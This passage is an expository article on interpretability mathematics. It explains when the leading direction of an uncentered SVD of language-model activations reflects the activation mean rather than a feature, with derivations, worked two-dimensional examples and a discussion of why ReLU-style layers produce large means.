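# Whether the Leading Direction of an Uncentered SVD of Model Activations Is the Mean or a Feature

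## Activation matrices, SVD and centering

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard operation of linear algebra that finds the directions along which the rows of a table of numbers are longest. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, apply it to the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The rows are often much longer along the first direction than along the others. If the researchers did not subtract the average of the rows beforehand, that direction may simply point toward the average. They need to rule this out before interpreting the direction as something the model represents, such as sentiment or topic.

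### From text to a matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes an activation vector for each token. This vector is a list of d numbers, where d is often in the thousands.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually take the vector from the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream as a shared channel between the parts of the model. For each token it starts out as the input embedding, the vector that stands for the bare token. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Leaving out normalization, the stream after layer ℓ is

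h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at layer 20 is therefore the sum of the embedding and forty additions. If a layer adds the same component to every token's vector, that component stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

To build an activation matrix X, a researcher runs text through a model and stacks the activation vectors from a chosen layer as rows, so that X has n rows and d columns. Papers define the rows differently. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), each row is one token position, so M sequences of L tokens give M × L rows. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), each row is the average of the activations from two or three requests for one software tool that the model can call.

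People look for directions in X because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for the hypothesis in a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. They used linear probes, which are classifiers that work from a weighted sum of the coordinates. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones but reached 99% at telling "my" pieces from "yours", so the information did lay along a direction, but the researchers had to probe for the right property to find it. However, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture, and Lee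 and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, is false.

Barez and colleagues use "feature" broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also has a causal bearing on it. SVD can only find directions, so this section uses a narrower sense. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents along a direction and that varies from one input to the next. The property must vary because a direction on which every token has the same value cannot be used to distinguish tokens.

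### Two decompositions

The SVD of X is the factorization X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors, which are orthogonal unit vectors in activation space. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal, and U has one row per token. A token's score on a direction v is the dot product of its activation vector with v, and the tokens' scores on the k-th right singular vector are the k-th column of U times σₖ.

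The first right singular vector, v₁, is the leading direction. Among all unit vectors v, it is the one that makes the sum of squared scores as large as possible:

v₁ maximizes Σᵢ (xᵢ · v)², where xᵢ is row i of X.

The maximum is σ₁². Nothing in the formula refers to an average. It measures how far the rows extend from zero.

Principal component analysis (PCA) has a different target. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define it as the search for the combination of variables with the greatest variance, and variance measures spread around an average. Write μ for the mean vector, the average of the rows of X, also called the offset, and m for its length. Then the first principal component direction, or centered PC1, is the unit vector that

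maximizes Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μ) · v)².

Centering X means subtracting μ from every row. Jolliffe and Cadima show that PCA is the SVD of the centered matrix. An uncentered SVD is the SVD of X itself.

Two d-by-d matrices sum up the difference. The covariance S is the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the rows, and centered PC1 is its top eigenvector, the direction that S stretches most. The second moment M is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and v₁ is the top eigenvector of M. (Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which changes no direction.) Multiplying out the brackets gives

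M = S + μμᵀ.

The two matrices are equal only when the mean vector is zero. Kim and You (2023) prove in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* that the matrices' leading directions still agree when a nonzero mean vector lies along centered PC1. In other cases, calculating how far apart the directions are takes more algebra.

If the rows form an elongated cloud of points far from the origin, the leading PCA direction runs along the cloud's long axis. The leading line of an uncentered SVD must pass through the origin, so it points toward the cloud, whatever the cloud's orientation.

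An example in the scikit-learn documentation for *TruncatedSVD*, an uncentered SVD routine, shows how the mean can produce a large first singular value. The example fills a 100-by-100 matrix with random numbers between 0 and 1, then sets half the columns to zero. There is nothing to discover in such data, yet the first singular value is 35.2 and the second is 4.6, a gap that would look like a major finding in a real model. The first component nevertheless accounts for only 1.6% of the variance, the least of the five components computed, while the second accounts for 5.1%. The 50 nonzero columns each average about 0.5, so the mean vector has a length of about 3.5. Because all 100 rows contain this vector, it produces a singular value of about √100 × 3.5, or 35.

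Using an uncentered SVD is not a mistake in itself, and *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) does so deliberately. The paper has one direction per benchmark for abstention, where a model withholds an answer, and uses SVD to find what those directions have in common. It scales each direction to unit length, stacks them and takes the first right singular vector. Centering would have removed much of the shared component. The paper uses SVD rather than a plain average partly because opposite directions would cancel in an average, but not in SVD, which squares the scores. It also notes that SVD returns a leading component even when the inputs are only weakly related, and so treats the one it found as a candidate to test.

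### How the step gets lost

PCA is usually computed either by finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix or by centering X and running an SVD. The SVD avoids storing the d-by-d covariance matrix, which Kim and You note takes up 18.6 GB at 50,000 coordinates. Software generally centers the data when it computes a covariance matrix, but users generally have to center the data themselves before running an SVD.

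In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, the covariance function subtracts the mean, but the SVD function factorizes whatever matrix the user passes in. Functions with "PCA" in the name tend to center the data. Scikit-learn's *PCA* does so, and PyTorch's *torch.pca_lowrank* does so by default. If a user switches centering off, the PyTorch function treats the input as already centered. Scikit-learn's *TruncatedSVD* does not center the data, so that it can work efficiently with sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros.

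The terms "SVD" and "PCA" can be confusing. Jolliffe and Cadima complain of an "unfortunate tendency in some fields" to use "SVD" only for the uncentered version, although PCA is also an SVD. In 2017 Ismael Lemhadri wrote to scikit-learn's mailing list that the help file for PCA didn't mention centering, and pointed to the line of source code that centers the data. Roman (2017), in *unclear help file for sklearn.decomposition.pca*, replied with a few lines of code that compared the PCA function with an SVD of X minus its column means. The help file now states that the function centers the data.

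A script that skips centering still runs without an error and returns a unit vector of the right size, and the plot can look fine too. Kim and You lined up the centered and uncentered results for the iris dataset, which has four measurements on each of 150 flowers. The two plots were very similar, though most of the points had shifted to some degree. Careful authors therefore state the centering step explicitly. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, for example, subtracts the grand mean of the tool vectors before taking the SVD.

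### Two ways to subtract a mean

Many transformers subtract a mean at every layer, but this is a different mean from the one subtracted when centering the activation matrix.

The operation in question is LayerNorm, which many transformers apply to a token's vector before an attention module or MLP uses it. For a vector x, LayerNorm computes

y = (x − a) / s,

where a is the average of that one vector's d coordinates and s is their standard deviation. (A learned scale and shift usually follow.) No other token enters the calculation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives a short proof of what the subtraction does geometrically: it removes the part of x that lies along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so that the remaining coordinates sum to zero. RMSNorm, a cheaper alternative, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and skips the subtraction.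 It removes neither kind of mean.

Centering works along the other axis of the matrix, averaging each coordinate over tokens. An example with three tokens and two coordinates is enough to show that neither operation can replace the other.

| | X | After centering | After subtracting each row's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (4, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Token B | (5, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
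| Token C | (6, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Average over tokens | (5, 2) | (0, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Average over coordinates for A, B, C | 2.5, 4, 4 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Centering makes the average over tokens zero, but not the averages within the three rows. The LayerNorm-style subtraction makes the row averages zero but leaves a mean vector of (1.5, −1.5). With only two coordinates, it also puts all three tokens on a single line. In a real model, it removes one direction out of thousands.

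*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that the internal vectors of language models have, on average, no component along the all-ones vector, whichever normalization the model uses, and calls LayerNorm's subtraction of that component redundant. This result concerns only one direction, so the mean vector can still have any length in the directions orthogonal to it. If the mean vector has almost no component along the all-ones vector, LayerNorm's subtraction removes almost nothing from it.

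*From Weights to Concepts* uses both operations in its study of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. It first adjusts the attention weights to remove the component along the all-ones vector, as LayerNorm does. Later it subtracts the average image embedding over a large dataset, because image and text embeddings cluster in separate regions. Only the second step is centering in the sense that matters for SVD.

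### What the leading direction reflects

Centering changes the leading direction of the small matrix, whose mean vector is (5, 2). An uncentered SVD gives v₁ ≈ (0.93, 0.38), which is within half a degree of the mean's direction. The three tokens all have fairly large positive scores on it: 4.1, 5.8 and 6.3. Centered PC1 is (0.71, 0.71), more than 20 degrees away. The centered tokens score −1.4, 0.7 and 0.7 on it, which separates A from B and C.

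A researcher looking for features wants a direction that reflects how the inputs differ. For the leading direction v₁ of a real model's activations, the researcher therefore has to check whether it reflects those differences or what all the inputs share.

As a rule of thumb, practitioners expect the leading direction of an uncentered SVD to be the mean. The LessWrong post *performing an svd on a time series matrix of gradient 1* ran an SVD on a sample of 300 or 400 gradients from training a small image classifier. A commenter asked whether the mean had been subtracted, because otherwise "the first component is probably the mean of the 300/400 weight vectors." The author promised to add this step. It could have changed the result, because the post counted the singular values above a tenth of the largest one, and leaving the mean in can inflate the largest.

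The vectors in that exchange came from training rather than from activations, but the arithmetic is the same for any matrix. Kim and You call the rule a folk theorem and think it "may be partially correct under restricted circumstances." *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that it held almost exactly for the output weights of three language models at the end of training. How well the rule holds for a given activation matrix depends on how long the mean vector is compared with the spread of the rows around it.

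## How the mean pulls the first singular vector

The identity M = S + μμᵀ includes both the length of the mean vector and the spread of the rows around it, and a formula for v₁ follows from it in a few lines of algebra. If we write each row as the mean plus a deviation, the cross terms vanish in the average because the deviations sum to zero. The matrix μμᵀ maps every vector to a multiple of μ, so it has rank one, and M is a rank-one update of S. Subtracting the mean therefore changes the matrix along only one direction, but this can rotate all of its eigenvectors.

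### A formula for v₁

Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of M, which equals σ₁²/n. Since v₁ is the matching eigenvector, Mv₁ = λv₁. Substituting for M gives

Sv₁ + (μ · v₁)μ = λv₁,

where μ · v₁ is the tokens' average score on v₁. Moving the first term to the other side gives

(λI − S)v₁ = (μ · v₁)μ.

If λ is larger than every eigenvalue of S, the matrix on the left has an inverse, and so

v₁ ∝ (λI − S)⁻¹μ.

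Kim and You quote this result from a 1980 paper by Cuppen on computing eigenvalues. It is easier to read along one centered principal direction at a time. Let e₁, e₂, … be the eigenvectors of S, so that e₁ is centered PC1, and let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances along them. If μⱼ is the mean's component along eⱼ, then the component of v₁ along eⱼ is proportional to

μⱼ / (λ − sⱼ).

If all the variances were equal, every component of the mean would have the same divisor, and v₁ would point exactly along the mean. When the variances differ, the divisor is smallest where the variance is greatest, so the formula enlarges the mean's components along high-variance directions relative to the others. This tilts v₁ from the mean toward the directions in which the tokens vary most.

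The eigenvalue λ comes from the same equation. Taking the dot product of both sides of the formula with μ, and cancelling the average score, leaves

1 = Σⱼ μⱼ² / (λ − sⱼ).

If the mean has a nonzero component along e₁, this equation has exactly one solution above s₁, because the right-hand side falls steadily from infinity to zero as λ increases from s₁.

Expanding the inverse as a series shows what happens as the mean grows:

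v₁ ∝ μ + Sμ/λ + S²μ/λ² + …

The first term is the mean, and the other terms tilt the singular vector away from it. Because λ is at least m², these other terms are small when the mean is long. They cause no tilt if the mean is an eigenvector of S, since S then only scales it.

### The formula in two dimensions

Suppose each row has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. Then S = diag(4, 1), and centered PC1 is the first axis regardless of the mean.

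If the mean lies at 45 degrees to both axes and m² = 9, then μ ≈ (2.12, 2.12) and the equation for λ gives 11.74. The formula then divides the mean's first component by 11.74 − 4 = 7.74 and its second by 11.74 − 1 = 10.74. Rescaling the result to unit length gives v₁ ≈ (0.81, 0.58), which is 35.8 degrees from the first axis and 9.2 degrees from the mean.

When a mean of length m lies at 45 degrees to centered PC1, the angle θ between v₁ and PC1 satisfies tan 2θ = m²/3. The table shows how v₁ changes as m increases.

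| m² | λ | Angle between v₁ and the mean | Angle between v₁ and centered PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 35.8° | 9.2° |
| 3 | 6.12 | 22.5° | 22.5° |
| 9 | 11.74 | 9.2° | 35.8° |
| 100 | 102.52 | 0.9° | 44.1° |

When the mean is short, v₁ is mostly centered PC1. As the mean gets longer, v₁ rotates gradually toward the mean direction, and at m² = 3 it is exactly halfway between the two. The uncentered SVD doesn't show where v₁ changes from mainly PC1 to mainly the mean. In the middle of the range, v₁ is a blend of the offset and the direction of greatest variance, so it has no single meaning.

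Now put the mean along the second axis, where the variance is lowest. M is then diag(4, 1 + m²). While m² is below 3, the first axis has the larger entry, so v₁ is centered PC1 and is perpendicular to the mean. Above 3, v₁ is the mean. At exactly 3 the two entries tie and every direction in the plane is equally good, so v₁ is undefined. A tiny change in the length of the mean can therefore turn v₁ by 90 degrees. (The formula with the inverse doesn't apply below the jump, because there λ equals 4, which is an eigenvalue of S.)

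Real means are never exactly perpendicular to centered PC1, so v₁ rotates quickly toward the mean as m² grows instead of jumping to it. With the mean at 85 degrees to centered PC1, v₁ is 9 degrees from centered PC1 when m² = 2 and 72 degrees from it when m² = 4. This case matters for activations because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. If the mean of a model's activations is unrelated to centered PC1, two layers or two samples of text with only slightly different means could have very different leading directions.

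When the mean lies along the first axis, M is diag(4 + m², 1), so v₁ lies along that axis regardless of the mean's length. Because the mean, v₁ and centered PC1 all lie along the same line, comparing their directions can't show whether v₁ comes from the offset or the variance. Either would produce the same direction.

### How long is long enough?

In *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models*, a white paper from a company that makes software for analyzing chemical measurements, Gallagher, O'Sullivan and Palacios (2020) call it a common misconception that the first component of uncentered data is the mean. They say it can at most point in the mean's direction. To judge when the mean dominates the first component, they offer a ratio, f, which is the sum of squares due to the mean, n times m², divided by the sum of squares about the mean. In the notation used here, f is m² divided by the total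 variance.

Gallagher and colleagues' main example is a two-dimensional cloud of points with its mean at (4, 2.3) and an f of 11.2. The mean accounts for 91.8% of the total sum of squares, and the first component accounts for 98.5%. They then moved the cloud toward the origin in steps until it was centered. The first component stayed within just over one degree of the mean as f fell to about 2.1.

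That threshold is specific to their data. In the 45-degree example above, an f of 2.1 corresponds to m² = 10.5, which puts v₁ 8 degrees from the mean. The percentages suggest why v₁ was closer to the mean in their data. The scatter about the mean made up 8.2% of the total sum of squares, and the first component captured most of it, about 6.7 percentage points, on top of the mean's share. So the cloud was already stretched roughly along its own mean, and there was little scatter in other directions to tilt v₁ away from it.

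With many coordinates, the ratio can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the rows have a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, and m² is 10. Then the mean accounts for only about 1% of the total sum of squares (f ≈ 0.01). But v₁ points exactly along the mean, because the variance is the same in every direction. Whether v₁ follows the mean depends on how m² compares with the variance in individual directions, and the total can be large even when each of those variances is small compared with m². For activation vectors with thousands of coordinates, m² should therefore be compared with s₁, the variance along centered PC1, before it is compared with the total.

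### The mean fraction

The angle between v₁ and the mean leaves out how much the tokens' scores on v₁ vary. The average of any set of squared numbers is the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the scores on v₁, this gives

λ = (μ · v₁)² + v₁ᵀSv₁.

The first term comes from the average score and the second from differences between tokens. The mean fraction of v₁ is the first term's share of the total, (μ · v₁)²/λ. The mean fraction of every other component is calculated the same way, from its own direction and eigenvalue.

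The SVD contains this number already. The mean vector is Xᵀ**1**/n, where **1** is the all-ones vector with one entry per token. Substituting X = UΣVᵀ gives

μ = Σₖ (σₖ/n)(uₖ · **1**) vₖ,

where uₖ is the k-th left singular vector, which holds the tokens' scores scaled to unit length. The mean is thus a weighted sum of the right singular vectors. A component gets a large weight if it has a large singular value and if its scores have a consistent sign, so that they don't cancel when added up.

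Let cₖ = (uₖ · **1**)/√n, the cosine between uₖ and the all-ones vector, and let λₖ = σₖ²/n. The expansion becomes μ = Σₖ √λₖ cₖ vₖ. Taking the dot product with vₖ and squaring gives (μ · vₖ)² = λₖcₖ², so the mean fraction of component k is cₖ². This fraction is 1 if every token has the same score, because uₖ is then parallel to the all-ones vector, and 0 if the scores average zero.

*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) gives the matching formula for the length of the mean, m² = Σₖ λₖcₖ², and uses it to show how much each component contributes. It also proves that after centering, the entries of every left singular vector with a nonzero singular value sum to zero, so all the mean fractions are zero.

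The left singular vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, so their squared cosines with any one vector add up to at most 1. The mean fractions therefore also add up to at most 1, and at most one component can have a mean fraction above a half. In the 45-degree example with m² = 9, the mean fractions are 0.75 for the first component and 0.10 for the second.

That example also shows that a high cosine with the mean is not enough to conclude that v₁ captures only the mean. The cosine between v₁ and the mean is 0.987, but the mean fraction is only 0.75, so a quarter of the sum of squared scores comes from differences between tokens. The scores average 2.96 with a standard deviation of 1.72. If they were normally distributed, about 4% of the tokens would have negative scores. The variance along v₁ is 2.97 out of a total of 5, so discarding v₁ as an offset would also discard 59% of the variance in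 the data.

The two numbers are linked by

mean fraction = cosine² × m²/λ.

The cosine measures only how closely v₁ aligns with the mean. The factor m²/λ compares the length of the mean with the size of the whole component, and it reduces 0.987 to 0.75. The next table shows how much the two numbers differ as the position of the mean changes, with S = diag(4, 1) throughout.

| Position of the mean | Cosine, m² = 1 | Mean fraction, m² = 1 | Cosine, m² = 9 | Mean fraction, m² = 9 |
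|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | 0.811 | 0.14 | 0.987 | 0.75 |
| Along the second axis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Along the first axis | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.69 |

In the bottom row, direction alone is not enough to tell whether the component is the mean or a feature, so the mean fraction is needed. If the mean shrinks further, to a length of 0.2, the cosine is still 1 but the mean fraction falls to 0.01. The scores then have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the component is almost entirely variation between tokens. A check that used only the cosine would dismiss it as the mean.

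The mean fraction can mislead when read without the cosine. A value of 0.5 means that the scores have a large average, but v₁ may still be well away from the mean vector. In the 45-degree case with m² = 3, for example, the mean fraction is 0.42 and v₁ is 22.5 degrees from the mean vector. A low mean fraction can also occur with a high cosine when a few extreme tokens supply most of the squared scores and pull the mean toward them.

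In the scikit-learn example with random numbers between 0 and 1, the first component is almost entirely the mean. Its singular value is 35.2 and there are 100 rows, so λ is about 12.4. The component's variance is less than 0.1 (1.6% of the total), so its mean fraction is about 0.995.

Singular values alone can also give a minimum for the mean fraction. Honeine proves that (μ · v₁)² is at least λ − s₁. The reason is that the variance along v₁ cannot exceed s₁, the greatest variance in any direction, so the average score has to supply the rest of λ. Dividing by λ gives

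mean fraction of v₁ ≥ 1 − s₁/λ.

The mean's share of the squared first singular value is at least 1 − s₁/λ, where λ is the squared first singular value before centering and s₁ is the one after. With the mean at 45 degrees and m² = 9, this minimum is 1 − 4/11.74 = 0.66, and the true share is 0.75. If centering barely changes the first singular value, the minimum is close to zero and doesn't show whether the mean's share is large or small.

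### Conditions for v₁ to be the mean

Kim and You test the folk theorem that v₁ points nearly along the mean when the mean is long. When the mean lies along centered PC1, as in their Proposition 1, the centered and uncentered SVDs differ only in the first singular value and the first left singular vector. Centering here changes the tokens' scores but not the directions, which is why a test on the left singular vector succeeds where a test on directions fails.

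They also write that an uncentered SVD can recover centered PC1 "only if" v₁ is parallel to the mean, but this condition isn't necessary. If the mean is short enough and lies along the second principal axis, v₁ is centered PC1 and is perpendicular to the mean.

For other cases, their Corollary 4 gives a guarantee. Write σ̄₁ and σ̄_d for the largest and smallest singular values of the centered matrix. For any c between 0 and 1, the cosine between v₁ and the mean is at least c in size if

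m² ≥ (σ̄₁² − σ̄_d²) / (n(1 − c²)).

Each squared centered singular value is n times a variance, so n cancels, and the guarantee becomes

cosine² ≥ 1 − (s₁ − s_d)/m².

Because v₁ maximizes the average squared score, its average squared score is at least that of the mean direction. The average squared score is at most s₁ + m² cosine² for v₁ and at least s_d + m² for the mean direction. Rearranging s₁ + m² cosine² ≥ s_d + m² gives the result.

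This bound is valid but loose. In the 45-degree example with m² = 9, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.816, or an angle of up to 35 degrees, when the true cosine is 0.987 and the true angle is 9.2 degrees. With m² = 3 it guarantees nothing, though the true cosine is 0.92. It requires an m² of about 151 to guarantee a cosine of 0.99, but 10.3 is enough in this example. The bound is loose because the proof allows for a worst case in which v₁ has the greatest variance of any direction and the mean has the least. Directions that are close together have similar variances, so this can't happen when v₁ is near the mean. With m² = 9, the variances along v₁ and the mean are 2.97 and 2.5, while the proof allows for 4 and 1.

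Real activations often have some directions with almost no variance. Then s_d is close to zero, and m² must be about 50 times s₁ to guarantee a cosine of 0.99. With a smaller m², v₁ may still point mostly along the mean, so failing to meet this condition is not evidence that v₁ is a feature.

Kim and You's Proposition 3 gives an inequality for an arbitrary unit vector z and wrongly concludes that, when it holds, the mean direction "is indeed the largest eigenvector" of XᵀX. The inequality only shows that the activations have a larger second moment along the mean direction than along that particular z. The required squared mean length, m², goes to infinity as z approaches the mean direction, so unless all the variances are equal, no mean is long enough to satisfy the inequality for every z. A long enough mean can bring the first singular vector, v₁, arbitrarily close to the mean direction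 without making the two equal.

Exact equality requires something else. Multiplying μ by M gives

Mμ = Sμ + m²μ,

which is a multiple of μ only if Sμ is. So the mean has to be an eigenvector of S, and its length does not enter into it. Length matters only for whether this eigenvector comes first. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper on large collections of trading signals, states the exact condition in two parts. M must not mix the mean direction with directions perpendicular to it, and the average squared score along the mean must be greater than along any perpendicular direction. The paper also points out that a mean direction can lead before centering and fail to lead afterward. The mean along the second axis is an example once m² is above 3: v₁ is the mean, but centering hands the lead back to the first axis.

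The other correction concerns sample size. Kim and You remark that their inequality is more likely to hold as n → ∞, without any assumptions about the distribution of the data. This is wrong because the squared centered singular values in the formula's numerator grow in proportion to n, which cancels the n in the denominator. With S = diag(4, 1), they are 4,000 and 1,000 for 1,000 tokens, and 4 million and 1 million for a million tokens. Their difference divided by n is 3 in both cases. Similarly, stacking a second copy of X under the first doubles n but leaves the mean, the covariance and v₁ unchanged. Running more text through a model therefore gives a more precise estimate of v₁ but does not bring v₁ closer to the mean.

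### What happens to the other components

Keeping the mean in the data adds exactly m² to the sum of the eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues of M are average squared scores, which sum to the total variance plus m². In the 45-degree example with m² = 9, the eigenvalues of S are 4 and 1, and those of M are 11.74 and 2.26. The first eigenvalue rises by 7.74 of the added 9, and the second by the other 1.26.

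Honeine proves a general limit on how this addition is shared out. If σ̄ⱼ is the j-th singular value after centering, then

σⱼ₊₁ ≤ σ̄ⱼ ≤ σⱼ.

The centered singular values fit between the uncentered ones, a pattern called interlacing. The second uncentered singular value is therefore never larger than the first centered one, so the mean can push only one singular value above the centered range. If an uncentered SVD gives two very large singular values, the mean cannot account for both, and the rows must vary strongly around it in at least one direction.

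Kim and You also have an interlacing result, but they state it with strict inequalities for a mean that lies along centered PC1. Their Corollary 2 implies that all the singular values after the first are then unchanged, so those inequalities can't be strict. Their proof uses Cuppen's theorem, which gives strict inequalities only when the mean has a component along every eigenvector of S, and here it has a component along only one. Honeine's version allows ties and makes no assumption about the mean's direction.

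In their Theorem 6, Kim and You assume that v₁ equals the mean direction and that the mean is long. They show that the sum of the first k + 1 squared singular values of X then differs by less than σ̄₁² from nm² plus the sum of the first k squared singular values of the centered matrix. They take this as approximate support for the practice of dropping the first component instead of centering, though they call the bound "rather crude." The theorem does not show that the remaining components match the centered ones, because two matrices can have similar totals of squared singular values while their singular vectors point in different directions.

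A relation between the directions themselves goes back to Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe, who compared the two kinds of PCA in *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009). Honeine gives a shorter proof of it. For any uncentered direction vₖ and any centered direction eⱼ,

(λₖ − sⱼ)(vₖ · eⱼ) = (μ · vₖ)(μ · eⱼ).

With k = 1, this is the tilt formula for one component at a time. If eⱼ is perpendicular to the mean, the right-hand side is zero, so eⱼ is perpendicular to every vₖ whose eigenvalue differs from sⱼ. It is therefore also an uncentered direction, with the same eigenvalue as before. The rank of such a direction can still change. If it is centered PC1, it becomes the second uncentered component once the mean is large enough to produce a component with a larger eigenvalue.

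In their 2016 review, Jolliffe and Cadima report that centered and uncentered analyses are more similar than one might expect, especially when the mean is large. Part of the reason is that a large mean pulls v₁ close to its own direction, which forces the other uncentered directions to be nearly perpendicular to the mean. If most of the centered directions were already nearly perpendicular to the mean, they reappear almost unchanged, one place further down. Honeine observed this shift in a small experiment that applied kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, to 200 points in a banana-shaped cloud. The first uncentered component followed the mean, and each later one resembled the centered component one rank above it.

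The match depends on those right angles. If the mean is at 45 degrees to both centered directions, the second uncentered direction also ends up about 45 degrees from both, no matter how long the mean becomes.

Honeine also proves that centered PC1 is always at least as close to v₁ as to the mean. In the example with m² = 9, centered PC1 is 35.8 degrees from v₁ and 45 degrees from the mean. His proof also implies that v₁ is at least as close to the mean as centered PC1 is. Neither result constrains v₁ much when centered PC1 is nearly perpendicular to the mean, so v₁ can then be far from both. With variances of 4, 3.99 and 0 along three axes and a mean of (0, 0.2, 1), v₁ lies almost along the second axis, 90 degrees from centered PC1 and about 75 degrees from the mean.

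*Topics in descriptive Principal Component Analysis* (Cadima, 1992) studies how principal components change when a projection removes part of the data. Centering is such a projection because it removes the part of each column of X along the all-ones vector. The analysis implies that the tokens' scores on centered PC1 can closely resemble only their scores on the first or second uncentered component, unless the second eigenvalue is close to the third or later ones. Components that have close counterparts keep their relative order.

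Cadima also proposed an index of similarity between the centered and uncentered data matrices, the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as one long vector. It equals √(V / (V + m²)), where V is the total variance. In the 45-degree example it is 0.60 when m² = 9 and 0.22 when m² = 100. Because the index compares whole matrices and the offset makes up a growing share of the uncentered one, it falls toward zero as the mean grows, even when all the centered directions survive. A low value therefore indicates a large mean, but checking whether the directions survive still requires comparing them one by one.

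## Why neural networks produce activations with a large mean

An uncentered SVD is misleading only when the mean vector is long compared with the spread of the rows around it. Neural networks produce long mean vectors for several reasons, some of which apply before training, when the weights are random, while others arise as the model learns.

### Activation functions with a positive average

An MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies an activation function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Since ReLU's output is never negative, its average output is positive unless it always returns zero.

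Suppose that the number z going into a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, with density φ. Its average output is

E[σ(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

The average of z² is 1, and by symmetry half of it comes from positive z, so E[σ(z)²] = 1/2. The average output therefore accounts for this share of the average squared output:

E[σ]² / E[σ²] = (1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.318.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) calls this quantity the activation moment ratio. It is 0.187 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and zero for tanh, whose outputs for z and −z cancel.

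If a layer's inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, a unit whose weight vector has length w has an average output of w/√(2π), regardless of the vector's direction. Every coordinate of the mean vector is therefore positive, and the mean accounts for the same 1/π share of the whole layer's energy (the sum of its squared activations).

The mean's 32% share is enough to dominate because the other 68% is spread over many directions. In a layer with 256 input coordinates and 1,024 units whose weight vectors are random and have length 1, m² is about 163 and the variance along centered PC1 is about 2.3, so the leading direction v₁ is almost exactly the mean.

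### The mean spike and stable rank

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, prove that this mean produces one very large singular value, or spike, in the matrix of a layer's outputs. They were trying to explain why Muon, an optimizer that works on the singular values of gradients, trains some networks faster than ordinary gradient descent. Their explanation depends on the stable rank of the activations:

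stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value).

The stable rank of the activation matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if all the energy lies along one direction, and it equals the ordinary rank r if the energy is spread evenly over r directions. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n, the number of activation vectors, gives (V + m²)/λ, where V is the total variance, m is the norm of the mean, and λ is the top eigenvalue of the second moment M. Since λ is at least m², the stable rank is at most (V + m²)/m², which is the reciprocal of the activation moment ratio. For ReLU this bound is π, so a layer with thousands of units can have a stable rank of about 3.

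Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove two versions of this for ReLU, each holding with high probability up to a small factor. The first assumes random Gaussian inputs and allows any first-layer weights, including trained ones. The second allows any inputs to the layer but assumes its weights are random. The second proof swaps the roles of inputs and units, so it averages over units instead of tokens. But if all the input vectors have the same length, as they do after a plain RMSNorm, that average has the same expected value for every token. The spike is then an offset in the sense used here.

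Everett measured the stable rank of layers with random weights and found that it was within 6% of the limit for each activation function with a nonzero average.

| Activation function | Moment ratio | Limit on stable rank | Measured stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.637 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| ReLU | 0.318 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| GELU | 0.187 | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| SiLU | 0.120 | 8.33 | 7.86 |
| tanh | 0 | none | 50.66 |

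Davis and Drusvyatskiy remark that these spikes "need not carry task-relevant signal." They contrast their work with studies of how a real signal in the data passes through a random network. In those studies, researchers center the activations to suppress the large outlier that the mean would otherwise produce.

Gated activation functions, which many recent language models use, are an exception. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the input, applies SiLU to one and multiplies the result by the other. With random weights, the two sums are nearly uncorrelated and the second averages zero, so the product also averages close to zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that SwiGLU layers had no mean spike at initialization and that the stable rank grew with width.

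They also tracked stable rank while training a small language model with the NanoGPT code. It stayed low throughout for the MLP activations, whose rank could have been as high as 3,072. A persistent mean could explain this, but so could a few extreme tokens, because a low stable rank shows only that one direction dominates.

### How means add up in the residual stream

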